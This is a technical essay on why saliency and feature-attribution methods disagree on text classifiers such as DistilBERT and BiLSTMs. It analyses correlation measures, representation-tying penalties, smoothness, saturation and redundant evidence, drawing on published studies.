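Jukić and colleagues also found that r was consistently higher than tau on their data, except for pairs where both were 1, and they treat the higher values as better estimates of agreement. But a higher value is not necessarily more accurate. A measure that always returned 1 would give the highest possible values, regardless of how well the methods agreed.

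The two measures also use different scales. If two sets of scores are jointly normal, then $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin r$, so an r of .50 corresponds to a tau of .33. On DistilBERT, the average r on the four datasets ranges from .28 to .36, which would correspond to a tau between .18 and .23, while the actual tau averages range from .15 to .18. Saliency scores are seldom normally distributed, so the conversion is rough, but it accounts for most of the gap between the two measures.

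Neely and colleagues report similar results with Pearson correlations and tau, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the low agreement on DistilBERT. Pearson's r is still a sensible choice for readers who care more about large differences in importance than about the exact order of minor words.

### A shared signal with independent noise

Pearson's r also depends on how much the scores vary within a text, which could make agreement differ between easy and ambiguous texts even if the methods are equally accurate on both. Suppose that two methods give token $i$ the scores

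$$a_i = s_i + e_i \qquad\qquad b_i = s_i + u_i$$

where $s_i$ is a signal that both methods pick up and $e_i$ and $u_i$ are their separate errors. Suppose also that the errors are independent of the signal and of each other, and have the same variance. The covariance of the two sets of scores is then just the variance of the signal, while the variance of each set is the sum of the signal variance and the noise variance. This gives

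$$r = \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

If the signal variance is four times the noise variance, r is .80. If it is half the noise variance, r is .33.

Three made-up texts of seven words show how this could happen with the same amount of noise:

| Shared scores | Signal variance | Noise variance | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word 1, six words 0 | .122 | .031 | .80 |
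| Four words .25 each, three words 0 | .015 | .031 | .33 |
| One word 1, one word −1, five words 0 | .286 | .031 | .90 |

The second text might be an easy review that praises the film four times, so the scores are spread more evenly across the words. The third might be an ambiguous review with one strong word for each label. Agreement is much lower on the easy review, although the methods' errors are the same size on all three texts.

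A less extreme difference in signal could produce the gap that Jukić and colleagues found. If the noise is equal, average correlations of .30 for easy texts and .44 for ambiguous ones imply, under this formula, that the signal variance is about 1.8 times as large on ambiguous texts.

A similar pattern appears in simulations by Koenen and Wright, who gave the variables weak, medium and strong effects. The scores matched the known effects better as the effects became stronger. But this was across instances of tabular data, and the networks had more trouble learning weak effects, so the result is only loosely comparable with results for the tokens of a text.

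One objection is that easy texts may have more signal. The model may be more confident about them, and for methods that satisfy completeness, the scores often add up to a larger total when the model is more confident. Larger scores tend to vary more, but the noise might grow with them, in which case only the relative sizes of the scores would matter. Another objection is that related methods, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, are unlikely to have independent errors. Shared errors raise the correlation r just as a true signal would.

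The explanation can be tested by comparing the scores directly as well as correlating them. Under the assumptions above, the average of $(a_i - b_i)^2$ is twice the noise variance, however flat or uneven the signal is. If this average is the same for easy and ambiguous texts while the scores vary less on easy ones, flatter scores explain the low agreement. If it is larger for easy texts, the methods diverge more there. The methods would have to explain the same output against comparable references. Otherwise, the scores would be in different units or contain the shifts that Koenen and Wright describe. Repeated runs of Grad-SHAP with different random samples would show how much of the noise comes from approximation. The calculation requires only the token scores and the training records, which Jukić and colleagues had to compute for their own analysis.

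Flatter scores could still make explanations less useful. In the first text, the important word scores 1 more than the others, while in the second the gap is only 0.25. If the noise in the table is normally distributed, a given unimportant word will outscore a given important one about 16% of the time in the second text and almost never in the first. A reader who looks only at the highest-scoring words will therefore misidentify the important ones more often in the second text, even though its scores are no less accurate.

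### Where the methods disagree

Kamp and co-authors have studied which tokens the methods disagree about. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six methods on DistilBERT, using SNLI sentence pairs in which people had marked the important words. The methods were LIME; a version of SHAP that perturbs the input; and the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input (which Integrated Gradients normally includes).

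The agreement measure compares the *k* tokens that each method scores highest. For two methods, it ranges from .5 for no overlap to 1 for identical choices. If each method picks four tokens, one shared token gives .57 and two give .67. Agreement between most pairs of methods rose as *k* increased, partly because two methods that select nearly every token must overlap. For the same reason, a fixed *k* makes agreement look higher on short texts.

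Kamp and colleagues proposed choosing *k* separately for each text and method, by counting the tokens that score higher than both of their neighbours and higher than the text's average. Compared with a fixed *k* of 4, about the number of words people marked, this raised agreement by only .02 for gradient times input and .01 for Integrated Gradients, even with the scores summed over pairs of methods. The number of tokens compared affects agreement, but choosing it more carefully removed little of the disagreement.

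Some of the remaining disagreement comes from methods selecting neighbouring words. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) examines two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that several methods had marked as important. The bare gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of 1,963 cases. In 899 of those, gradient times input selected "the" or another determiner. When Kamp and colleagues counted two methods as agreeing if they selected any word in the same phrase, average agreement rose from .61 to .69, while agreement between random selections rose only from .54 to .57.

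Whether this makes the disagreement harmless depends on the task. Highlighting "the" instead of "ships" still directs the reader to the right phrase. In a film review, highlighting "film" instead of "dull" would hide the reason for the prediction. With some methods, punctuation also took up about a tenth of the top four places. Jukić and colleagues had removed punctuation, so it can't have contributed to their results.

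Kamp and colleagues suggest that a method that disagrees with most others is probably among the less faithful, since a result is more likely to be right if different approaches confirm it. They therefore suspect gradient times input and their version of Integrated Gradients, which often agreed less with other methods than with shuffled copies of their own scores. But both did better than the shuffled copies when Kamp and colleagues changed the threshold for counting a token as important. The argument also requires the methods to be independent, and LIME and SHAP, the pair that agreed most, both work by perturbing the input.

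Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested the argument on generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of commas and full stops. They assigned the labels at random, so there was no reason for any token to get a high score. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on three such datasets, with ten random seeds each. As expected, the models performed at chance level. If neither the saliency method nor the model is biased, the top-scoring token should be equally likely to appear in any position.

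The top tokens were often unevenly distributed. On ModernBERT with commas and full stops, the bare gradient's top tokens were heavily concentrated at the start of the sequence, while those from Integrated Gradients were spread more evenly across positions but were more often full stops than commas. The distribution generally depended less on position and more on the particular token for ModernBERT than for BERT. Some of this unevenness may be faithful, since a model trained on random labels may still rely on some positions or tokens more than others. But differences between methods on the same trained model can't come from the model alone.

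In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose position preferences differed most from the others' was also the furthest from an even distribution. In five of the six, that method was the bare gradient. This somewhat supports the majority argument, but we would expect the same result whenever most methods are close to even and one is not. If most methods had shared a preference for the first token, the method that differed most could have been the most accurate.

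Preferences like these also undermine the assumption of independent noise, because two methods that share a preference will agree even when their scores reflect nothing about the model. They probably matter most when the signal is weak, as with the random labels. If easy texts do have flatter scores, a method's preferences could affect more of the top-scoring words in those texts, but these experiments did not sort texts by how quickly the model learned them.

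## What happens when training is changed to separate token representations

Jukić and colleagues suspected that saliency methods disagree because each word's hidden state also carries information about the surrounding words. If the hidden states for "the", "film" and "great" become nearly identical, each represents the whole text more than its own word, and importance becomes hard to trace to one word. They call this representation entanglement. To test the idea, they retrained their models with two penalties from earlier work on making attention weights better explanations, then measured agreement between the saliency methods again.

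### Entangled hidden states and attention

The problem is easiest to see with attention. With attention weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1, the vector for the whole text is

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

If every hidden state is the same vector $h$, then $s = h$ whatever the weights are. A weight of .9 on "great" explains nothing in that case, because the model would make the same prediction if the .9 were on "the".

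Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how close LSTMs come to this extreme. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\Bigl(h_t, \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j\Bigr)$$

A conicity of 1 means all the hidden states point in the same direction. Unrelated directions still give a value above 0, because each state is part of the mean. For $T$ states of equal length at right angles to each other, conicity is $1/\sqrt{T}$, or .24 for a sentence of 17 words. In line with this, random directions gave .25 on the short sentences of SST-2 and .08 on the much longer IMDB reviews. The LSTM's hidden states had conicities of .68 and .69 on the same two datasets.

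Mohankumar and colleagues then added a constant multiple of conicity to the training loss. Conicity fell to .20 on SST-2 and .08 on IMDB, while accuracy fell from 81.79% to 79.95% on SST-2 and from 89.49% to 88.54% on IMDB. Randomly shuffling the attention weights now changed the model's output much more than before, a result that bears on whether the model depends on the weights. The weights also correlated better with Integrated Gradients on SST-2 (.79, up from .62) and IMDB (.78, up from .68), but the correlation fell from .38 to .26 on SNLI. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation dropped from 28.6% to 3.1%. Annotators preferred the new model's highlights in 72.3% of comparisons, which is evidence of plausibility.

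The second penalty, tying, comes from Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*. They argued that a model trained only to classify whole texts has no reason to preserve information about individual words. Tying penalizes the squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding $e_t$ of its own word:

$$\text{tying}(H, E) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

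On SST-2, shuffling the attention weights lowered the base model's F1 by 5.0 points and the tied model's by 18.0. On IMDB, the losses were 13.4 and 43.3 points. Tutek and Šnajder also estimated the mutual information between hidden states and embeddings, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. It was roughly twice as high in the tied model as in the base model on both datasets.

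They found a vivid sign of entanglement by applying the model's final layer to one hidden state at a time. This layer is linear, so the score $z$ for the whole text is a weighted average of the scores for the individual states:

$$z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \, (w \cdot h_t + b)$$

In one SST-2 sentence, the base model predicted almost the same probability from most single words as from the whole sentence, because neutral words had taken on the sentence's sentiment. With tying, the probabilities for neutral words stayed closer to .5, and the average probability per word on SST-2 fell from .71 to .59.

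Tying requires each hidden state to resemble its own word as well as to differ from the others. This matters for explanations because if every hidden state moved one position to the right, each attention weight would point to the wrong word. Tying would penalize that shift, but conicity would stay the same.

The argument from entanglement is weaker for saliency methods than for attention. Attention weights apply to hidden states, so we can learn little about the words from them if the states are interchangeable. Gradients go back to the embeddings, and the chain rule accounts for how each word affected every hidden state, however similar those states are. Jukić and colleagues hypothesize that saliency methods still can't properly separate the words' contributions on the way back. They don't derive this, so their evidence is what happened when they trained with the penalties.

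### The effect on agreement

Both models were trained with each penalty. The table shows the average Pearson agreement and the change in test F1 from the base model (last two columns).

| Model | Dataset | Base | Conicity | Tying | F1 change, conicity | F1 change, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SUBJ | .31 | .48 | .57 | −.03 | .00 |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | .28 | .27 | .60 | .00 | −.01 |
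| DistilBERT | TREC | .35 | .34 | .53 | .00 | −.01 |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | .36 | .42 | .51 | .00 | +.02 |
| BiLSTM | SUBJ | .66 | .70 | .88 | −.02 | −.03 |
| BiLSTM | SST-2 | .65 | .90 | .86 | −.02 | .00 |
| BiLSTM | TREC | .52 | .98 | .93 | −.03 | .00 |
| BiLSTM | IMDB | .72 | .64 | .80 | −.01 | −.03 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight cases. On DistilBERT, average agreement over the four datasets rose from .33 to .55. Kendall's tau also rose, from .18 to .36 on SUBJ for example, so the improvement isn't confined to one or two dominant words.

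Conicity had mixed results. It raised the BiLSTM's agreement on TREC to .98 but lowered it on IMDB, and it raised DistilBERT's agreement only on SUBJ and IMDB. The strength of the penalty may partly explain this. Jukić and colleagues aimed to use the strongest penalty that lowered validation F1 by no more than three points. For conicity on DistilBERT, they used a weight of 5 on SUBJ and 1 on IMDB, but only 0.1, the smallest value they tried, on SST-2 and TREC. Even at that weight, validation F1 on TREC was five points below the base model's, a larger drop than they aimed to allow. Separating DistilBERT's hidden states by angle may be hard to do without harming its predictions.

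The changes in F1 are small partly because of this selection rule. They do not show whether the retrained model reaches its answers in the same way as the base model.

Jukić and colleagues read the higher agreement as a sign that the penalties reduced entanglement. But they don't report conicity before and after training, or any other direct measure of how similar the hidden states were. Without one, the argument is circular, because it treats higher agreement as both the effect of lower entanglement and the evidence for it. Tutek and Šnajder's 2020 results make it likely that entanglement fell in the BiLSTM, the type of model they used. Those results are weaker support for DistilBERT, which has several layers. In a preliminary test with deeper LSTMs, tying tended to increase sensitivity to shuffled attention less as Tutek and Šnajder added layers, though they regard those results as far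 from conclusive.

### Smoothness and crowding

To explain why some instances gained more than others, Jukić and colleagues examined the vector that represents the whole text just before the final layer. For each instance, they measured the distance from its vector to that of the nearest other instance, and the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the vector's derivatives with respect to the word embeddings. When the norm is small, small changes to the embeddings barely move the vector, and they call such a region smooth.

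They describe these measurements as "local curvature", but a gradient norm measures slope. For example, the function $f(x) = 100x$ has a large gradient and no curvature. The difference matters here because Integrated Gradients and plain gradients diverge when the slope changes along the path, not simply when it is steep.

The table gives the correlations of both measurements with the training record, averaged over the four datasets.

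| | Base: gradient norm | Base: distance to nearest instance | Tied: gradient norm | Tied: distance to nearest instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training confidence | −.39 | −.53 | −.03 | .25 |
| Closeness | .52 | .72 | .05 | −.39 |
| Variability | .46 | .64 | .06 | .16 |

In the base models, easy instances tend to lie in smooth, crowded regions and ambiguous ones in steep, sparse regions. With tying, the correlation between training confidence and gradient norm nearly disappears, ranging from −.11 to .05 across datasets. The correlation between variability and gradient norm also averages near zero, but this average is less meaningful because the correlation is −.23 on SST-2 and .30 on IMDB.

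After tying, however, instances with high training confidence tend to be less crowded, meaning farther from their neighbours, and on IMDB this correlation reaches .50. The correlation between distance and variability stays positive, and the one between distance and closeness on IMDB goes from .70 to −.74, so Jukić and colleagues' description of the correlations with distance as weaker and reversed in sign isn't true of all of them. Tying rearranged the space, but an instance's position in it is still related to its training record.

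Jukić and colleagues propose that smoothness causes the low agreement on easy instances, but they never correlate gradient norm with agreement, and the published correlations don't determine what that correlation would be. For example, if agreement correlated with training confidence at −.30, the −.39 correlation between confidence and gradient norm would allow any correlation between agreement and gradient norm from −.76 to almost 1. They had agreement and gradient norm for every instance, so they could easily have calculated the correlation.

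### Whether the gap closes

Their results indirectly test whether smoothness alone explains the low agreement on easy instances. In the tied models, easy instances no longer lie in noticeably smoother regions, so under that explanation the gap between ambiguous and easy instances should have mostly closed.

| Dataset | Easy, tied | Ambiguous, tied | Hard, tied | Ambiguous minus easy, base | Ambiguous minus easy, tied |
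|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .52 | .74 | .57 | .20 | .22 |
| SST-2 | .57 | .63 | .55 | .12 | .06 |
| TREC | .49 | .62 | .40 | .17 | .13 |
| IMDB | .48 | .59 | .51 | .08 | .11 |
| Mean | .52 | .65 | .51 | .14 | .13 |

Agreement rose by about .2 in both groups, but the average gap between them barely changed. It narrowed on SST-2 and TREC and widened slightly on SUBJ and IMDB. If we again assume a shared signal with independent noise, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in the tied model is still about 1.7 times as high for ambiguous instances as for easy ones, compared with 1.8 times in the base model. Tying seems to have improved the ratio by a similar factor for both groups.

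This counts against smoothness as the whole cause, but it could still play a smaller part. The gradient norm describes the vector before the final layer, and the output probability can be flat where that vector is not. A correlation near zero also doesn't rule out a nonlinear relation. Jukić and colleagues don't state which of their two models the correlations describe, while the group figures are almost certainly DistilBERT's. If they sorted instances by each model's own training record, the tied model's easy group also contains some different texts, because tying lowered DistilBERT's confidence and made its predictions more variable during training. The gap on SST-2 halved, so smoothness may matter on some datasets, but without the spread between runs, the change could also be chance.

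In the base model, agreement was somewhat higher for hard-to-learn instances than for easy ones. In the tied model, the two groups' averages are nearly equal, at .51 and .52, and ambiguous instances average much higher. Agreement is therefore low where the model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong. This fits the view that confidence matters, rather than ease, better than the base model's results did. Tying also made DistilBERT less confident overall, which might explain some of the general rise in agreement.

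### Better explanations or a simpler model

Tying could also raise agreement by making the model so simple that the methods have little left to disagree about. Suppose the penalty worked perfectly, so that $h_t = e_t$, and suppose the attention weights were fixed. The score would then be a plain sum over words:

$$z = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \, w \cdot e_t$$

The gradient is the same everywhere, so with all-zero embeddings as the reference input, Integrated Gradients gives word $t$ the score $\alpha_t \, w \cdot e_t$. DeepLIFT gives the same score because the slope between the reference and the real input equals the gradient. The Shapley value is also the same, because adding the word changes the sum by the same amount whichever words are already there. All three methods are right, and the correlation between any two of them is exactly 1.

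Real tied models are more complicated than this because their attention weights depend on the hidden states and the penalty competes with the classification loss. DistilBERT's agreement of .51 to .60 also suggests that it is still far from a sum over words. The BiLSTM's agreement of .80 to .93 makes it more plausible that the BiLSTM is close to one.

F1 can't show whether a tied model still uses context, because some of these tasks hardly require it. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a simple network with attention that processes each word's embedding separately. It reached 80.05% on SST-2 and 88.29% on IMDB, within a third of a percentage point of the LSTM with the conicity penalty. A tied model could therefore stop using most of the context on these two datasets with almost no loss in F1.

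However, a model can keep its hidden states separate and still use context when the task requires it. On a question-answering task where the model has to find the one sentence in a short story that gives a person's location, the context-free network got 42% right and the LSTM with the conicity penalty got 100%. It is less clear whether tying also allows this, since it pulls each state towards an embedding that contains no context.

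One could check whether the tied model relies less on word order by shuffling the words in each test text and seeing whether its F1 falls much less than the base model's. Comparing the two models on phrases such as "not good" and "not bad" would be a more targeted test. Jukić and colleagues report neither test.

The gain would still be useful if retraining had made the model simpler. If two models classify equally well and saliency methods accurately describe only one of them, that is a good reason to deploy that one. But the scores explain only the retrained model. Someone who needs to know why an existing model rejected an application can't train a tied version and use its explanations instead.

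### Training for agreement directly

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to make explanation methods agree. Their loss has one term for accuracy and another, weighted by a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, that rewards correlation between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They used small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, so their results may not carry over to text.

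The training increased agreement between explanation methods, even those that were not part of the loss. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on unseen instances. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, it rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ grew but stayed above that of a linear model. On electricity price data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

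Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the methods now agreed on uninformative scores. They added random features that could not help the prediction and counted how often at least one ranked among the five highest-scoring features. With LIME on the electricity data, the rate was 11.8% of instances after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. With SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to below 1%. This is better evidence than agreement alone because the random features provide a partial ground truth. It rules out one kind of failure, but the methods could still assign the wrong relative importance to the real features.

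They also tested whether their models had become more linear. They fitted a linear function to the model's output on random planes through three data points, and the error shrank as $\lambda$ grew. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, reduced the error by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement, so they conclude that linearity alone is not enough.

If so, the model becoming simpler may not fully explain why agreement rises with tying. But I wouldn't rely much on the comparison, because Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the error in absolute units, and weight decay tends to shrink a model's outputs. Halving every output halves the error without making the function any straighter. Dividing the error by the spread of the outputs would have removed this problem.

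Training for agreement also makes agreement useless as evidence of faithfulness, because the loss directly rewards it. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and see the benefit as making the choice of method matter less. Agreement is better evidence under tying, because the tying loss doesn't include saliency scores and the rise in agreement is a side effect.

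### Later work on smooth representations

Two of the researchers behind the 2023 study went on to make models smoother on purpose. Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, penalized both slope and curvature at every layer:

$$\Omega = \sum_{k} \lambda_k \Bigl( \lVert J^{(k)} \rVert_F + \sum_{d} \lVert H_d^{(k)} \rVert_F \Bigr)$$

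Here $J^{(k)}$ contains the first derivatives of layer $k$'s output with respect to the word embeddings, and $H_d^{(k)}$ contains the second derivatives of one randomly chosen component of that output. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The first term is essentially the gradient norm from the 2023 study, but applied throughout the network.

With the penalty applied to additional unlabelled text, the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from .752 to .783 for BERT and from .868 to .895 for LLaMA-2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters. The predicted probabilities also became more accurate. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, fell from .213 to .184 for BERT and from .167 to .089 for LLaMA-2-7b.

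Smoothness has a similar role in their other work. *Smooth Sailing* (2022) uses the distribution of smoothness across a model's layers to decide when to stop training, because that distribution flattens in overfitted models. Jukić's doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), treats smooth representations as a way to build robust models that need less labelled data.

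This programme is in tension with the explanation proposed in 2023. If smooth surroundings make saliency methods disagree, then training that makes a model smoother everywhere should lower agreement, and better predictions would come along with worse explanations. But the penalty on second derivatives should raise agreement, because it makes the slope more constant, which should bring the gradient at the input closer to the average gradient along the path that Integrated Gradients uses.

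Jukić and Šnajder trained their models with and without the second-derivative term but didn't measure saliency agreement in either version, and no later publication appears to have done so. Comparing agreement in the two versions, separately for easy and ambiguous texts, would test whether smoothness is a cause more directly than tying can, because tying changes both what the hidden states represent and how steeply they respond to the input.

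## Saturation, redundant evidence and shortcuts as causes

Saliency methods agree least on easy instances, and Jukić and colleagues hypothesize that this is because such instances contain several pieces of evidence for the same label. In an easy review, such as "superb acting, a wonderful script, I loved it", changing any one word barely moves the predicted probability. Methods that rely on gradients or on differences passed back through the network then have little to measure, so their scores diverge. An ambiguous review, such as "superb acting, dreadful script", contains evidence for both labels, so a small change can reverse the prediction. This makes it clear which words matter, so the methods agree.

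They present this as a conjecture, and any of its three steps could be wrong. Easy texts might not contain more redundant evidence than other texts, redundant evidence might not make the output flat, and a flat output might not make saliency methods disagree. Some algebra is enough to check the last step.

### A flat output probability

A two-class model turns its score $z$ into a probability with the function $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The derivative of this function is

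$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1 + e^{-z})^2} = p(1-p)$$

The gradients of $p$ equal those of $z$ times this factor, so they are about 25 times smaller when the model is 99% sure than when it is undecided, an effect called output saturation.

But the factor is the same for every token. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and −1 for $z$, their scores for $p$ are .5, .25 and −.25 when $p$ is .5, and about .020, .010 and −.010 when $p$ is .99. The second set of scores is much smaller, but its correlation with any other set is the same, so small gradients aren't necessarily noisy.

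This also holds for methods that use a reference input, provided that $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. Every gradient along the path is then a multiple of the same weights $w_i$, so Integrated Gradients gives scores proportional to $w_i(x_i - x_i')$. DeepLIFT gives the same scores, because it also multiplies these products by a single constant and both sets of scores must add up to the same change in output. With one shared reference, all four methods in the study would correlate at exactly 1, whether the prediction had a probability of .51 or .99. A flat output probability therefore can't cause disagreement unless the score $z$ also responds unevenly to the input.

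Methods that remove whole words are a partial exception, because removal is not a small change. Suppose $z$ is 6 and two words contribute 2 and 1 to it. Removing them one at a time lowers the probability by .0155 and .0042, so the first word looks almost four times as important as the second, although it contributes only twice as much. The two words are still ranked in the same order, and none of the four methods in the study removes whole words.

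Many classifiers compute a separate score, or logit, for each label and turn the logits into probabilities together. With two labels, the derivation also requires $z$ to be the difference between the logits, because the probabilities depend only on that difference. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing any of the probabilities.

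For example, let the logits be $3x_1 + 5x_2$ for "positive" and $x_1 + 5x_2$ for "negative". A method that explains only the positive logit ranks $x_2$ first. The difference between the logits is $2x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on the prediction. If all four methods explained the same single logit, they would share this error, which could raise their agreement.

### Saturation inside the network

Saturation can also occur before the network computes $z$, and may affect some words more than others there. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use a reference input to overcome saturation. If this fully worked, saturated texts would be no harder to explain than other texts, and the hypothesis would fail for these methods, which Jukić and colleagues tested.

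Some evidence suggests that Integrated Gradients only partly solves the saturation problem. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, studied three image classifiers on 2,500 photographs. They split the path from the reference to each image at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total change. For Inception-v3, this point was on average 28% of the way along the path. The scores from the remaining, nearly flat stretch were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the steep stretch. For the other two networks, they were 1.7 to 1.8 times as large.

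This is consistent with completeness, which constrains only the sum of the scores. The flat stretch accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but two pixels could still receive scores of 5.0 and −4.9 there, which add up to 0.1.

The scores from the flat stretch were also noisier. On Inception-v3, slight random changes to the image shifted them by up to 67% of their own size on average, compared with 53% for scores from the steep stretch. When Miglani and colleagues blanked out pixels in order of importance, the steep-stretch scores better separated pixels that affected the output from those that did not. They recommend checking how the output changes along the path and, if much of the path is flat, also computing the scores from the steep stretch alone.

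Saturation could explain the hypothesized effect for the methods in the study. If a model becomes certain about an easy text early on the path, Integrated Gradients gets much of its score from noise on the part of the path where the output no longer changes. Grad-SHAP samples from the same kind of path and would pick up similar noise. DeepLIFT's basic rule would avoid this noise because it compares only the two ends of the path. On DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients agrees much better with Grad-SHAP than with DeepLIFT, but the two path methods would give similar results even without saturation.

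It is unknown whether the flat stretch is longer for easy texts, and results on photographs may not carry over to sentences. To test whether noise from the flat stretch causes the low agreement, one could recompute Integrated Gradients for each text using only the steep part of the path. If it does, the scores should move closer to DeepLIFT's, and more so on easy texts than on ambiguous ones.

Miglani and colleagues explained logits, but they note that explaining the probability instead can shrink the gradients on the flat stretch where the probability approaches 1, because of the factor $p(1-p)$. Explaining probabilities could therefore reduce this kind of noise on confident predictions, although it can also make Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT disagree when $z$ responds unevenly to the input.

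Confidence does more damage in a related task, finding the training documents responsible for a language model's answer. Many methods compare gradients of the training loss. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, contains a factor of $1 - p$ for each token in the document. A token predicted with probability .99 gets a weight of .01, while one predicted with probability .5 gets a weight of .5. This factor differs between tokens, unlike the one in the saliency derivation, so it can change their ranking.

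Yu and colleagues trained models on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. In one example, a document containing the relevant fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000, but it ranked first once they switched to a loss without the factor. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK, an established method, went from recovering about .9 of the right documents to below .1. These results concern training documents rather than the words of an input, so they support the hypothesis only by analogy.

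### Redundancy in a three-word example

A small function shows how redundant evidence can separate two saliency methods even when the output stays the same:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = .9\,(x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2) + .1\,x_3$$

Each input is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. The first two words could be "superb" and "wonderful". Either one raises the output by .9, but having both raises it no further. The third is a weaker word that adds .1 regardless of the others.

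The gradient for the first word is $.9(1 - x_2)$, which is zero when the second word is present. Integrated Gradients starts from an all-zero reference input and averages this gradient as both words are gradually added. The result is .45.

| Words present | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0, 0, .1 | .45, .45, .1 | −1 |
| First and third | 1 | .9, 0, .1 | .9, 0, .1 | 1 |

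Removing a redundant word takes the correlation from one extreme to the other, even though the model outputs 1 in both cases and so is equally confident. The cases differ only in whether one strong word has a substitute. This suggests that redundant evidence could produce both confidence and disagreement in real texts, so the two might occur together without one causing the other.

Both methods are correct. Gradient times input shows that a small change to "superb" has no effect while "wonderful" is present, and Integrated Gradients divides the total change in the model's output from the reference among the words.

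However, the example doesn't explain the disagreement in the 2023 study, which didn't include gradient times input. The Shapley values for all three words are also .45, .45 and .1, the same as Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT gives these scores too if one builds the function from the operations that its basic rule covers:

$$f = .9\,\bigl(1 - \max(0, \, 1 - x_1 - x_2)\bigr) + .1\,x_3$$

This version has the same output for every combination of present and absent words. The term inside the maximum falls by 2 from its reference value, while the maximum falls by 1, so each of the first two words gets half of 0.9.

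Redundancy could still affect the study's methods when the model multiplies values together. DeepLIFT's basic rule covers weighted sums and functions of a single number, but not the product $x_1 x_2$ in the first version. An implementation that used the ordinary gradient for the product would give scores of 0, 0 and .1, which correlate with the Integrated Gradients scores at −1. DistilBERT's attention layers multiply values that depend on different words, and Jukić and colleagues don't report how their implementation treated these products. One could test whether this is a serious problem by checking, separately for easy and ambiguous texts, whether the DeepLIFT scores add up to the change in output.

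Redundancy could also lower agreement without any saturation, through the flatter scores discussed earlier. Suppose that $k$ words in a text of $T$ words share a total score of 1 equally and the others get 0. The variance of the scores is then

$$\frac{1}{kT} - \frac{1}{T^2}$$

In a text of 20 words, the signal variance is .0475 with one important word, .0225 with two and .0100 with four. Under the earlier model of a shared signal with independent noise, the signal variance must differ by a factor of about 1.8 between easy and ambiguous texts to produce the gap in agreement. Going from one important word to two reduces it by a factor of 2.1.

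This version of the hypothesis fits the tying experiment better than the original does. Tying removed most of the relation between training confidence and smoothness, but the gap in agreement remained. Tying couldn't remove repeated praise from the reviews, so the scores on easy texts could still be spread over more words. This version of the hypothesis still assumes equal noise in both groups.

### Redundancy in real inputs

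In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) examined whether real texts contain this much redundant evidence. They repeatedly deleted a word that seemed unimportant, meaning one with a low gradient-times-input score, and checked that the prediction stayed the same. They also tried several orders of removal to find the shortest text that kept the prediction.

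The models needed very little text. The shortened versions averaged 2.3 words for questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), 1.5 words for the second sentence in SNLI pairs and 2.3 words for questions about images. When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model's answer stayed correct and its confidence rose from .78 to .91. But people's score on the SQuAD questions fell from 81 to 32 when they saw only the shortened versions.

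This shows that most of the removed words were unnecessary, but they may have carried no evidence at all rather than redundant evidence. A better sign of redundancy is that the search often found several shortened versions of the same minimal length for one input, though these versions could share words.

Feng and colleagues also shortened only one part of each input, and the model may have taken most of its evidence from the part left complete, which was the paragraph, the first sentence or the image. They attributed the result largely to overconfidence, since models can be very sure of their predictions on nonsense. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs, the average length of the shortened SQuAD questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. How far an input can be shortened therefore depends on the model as well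 as the text.

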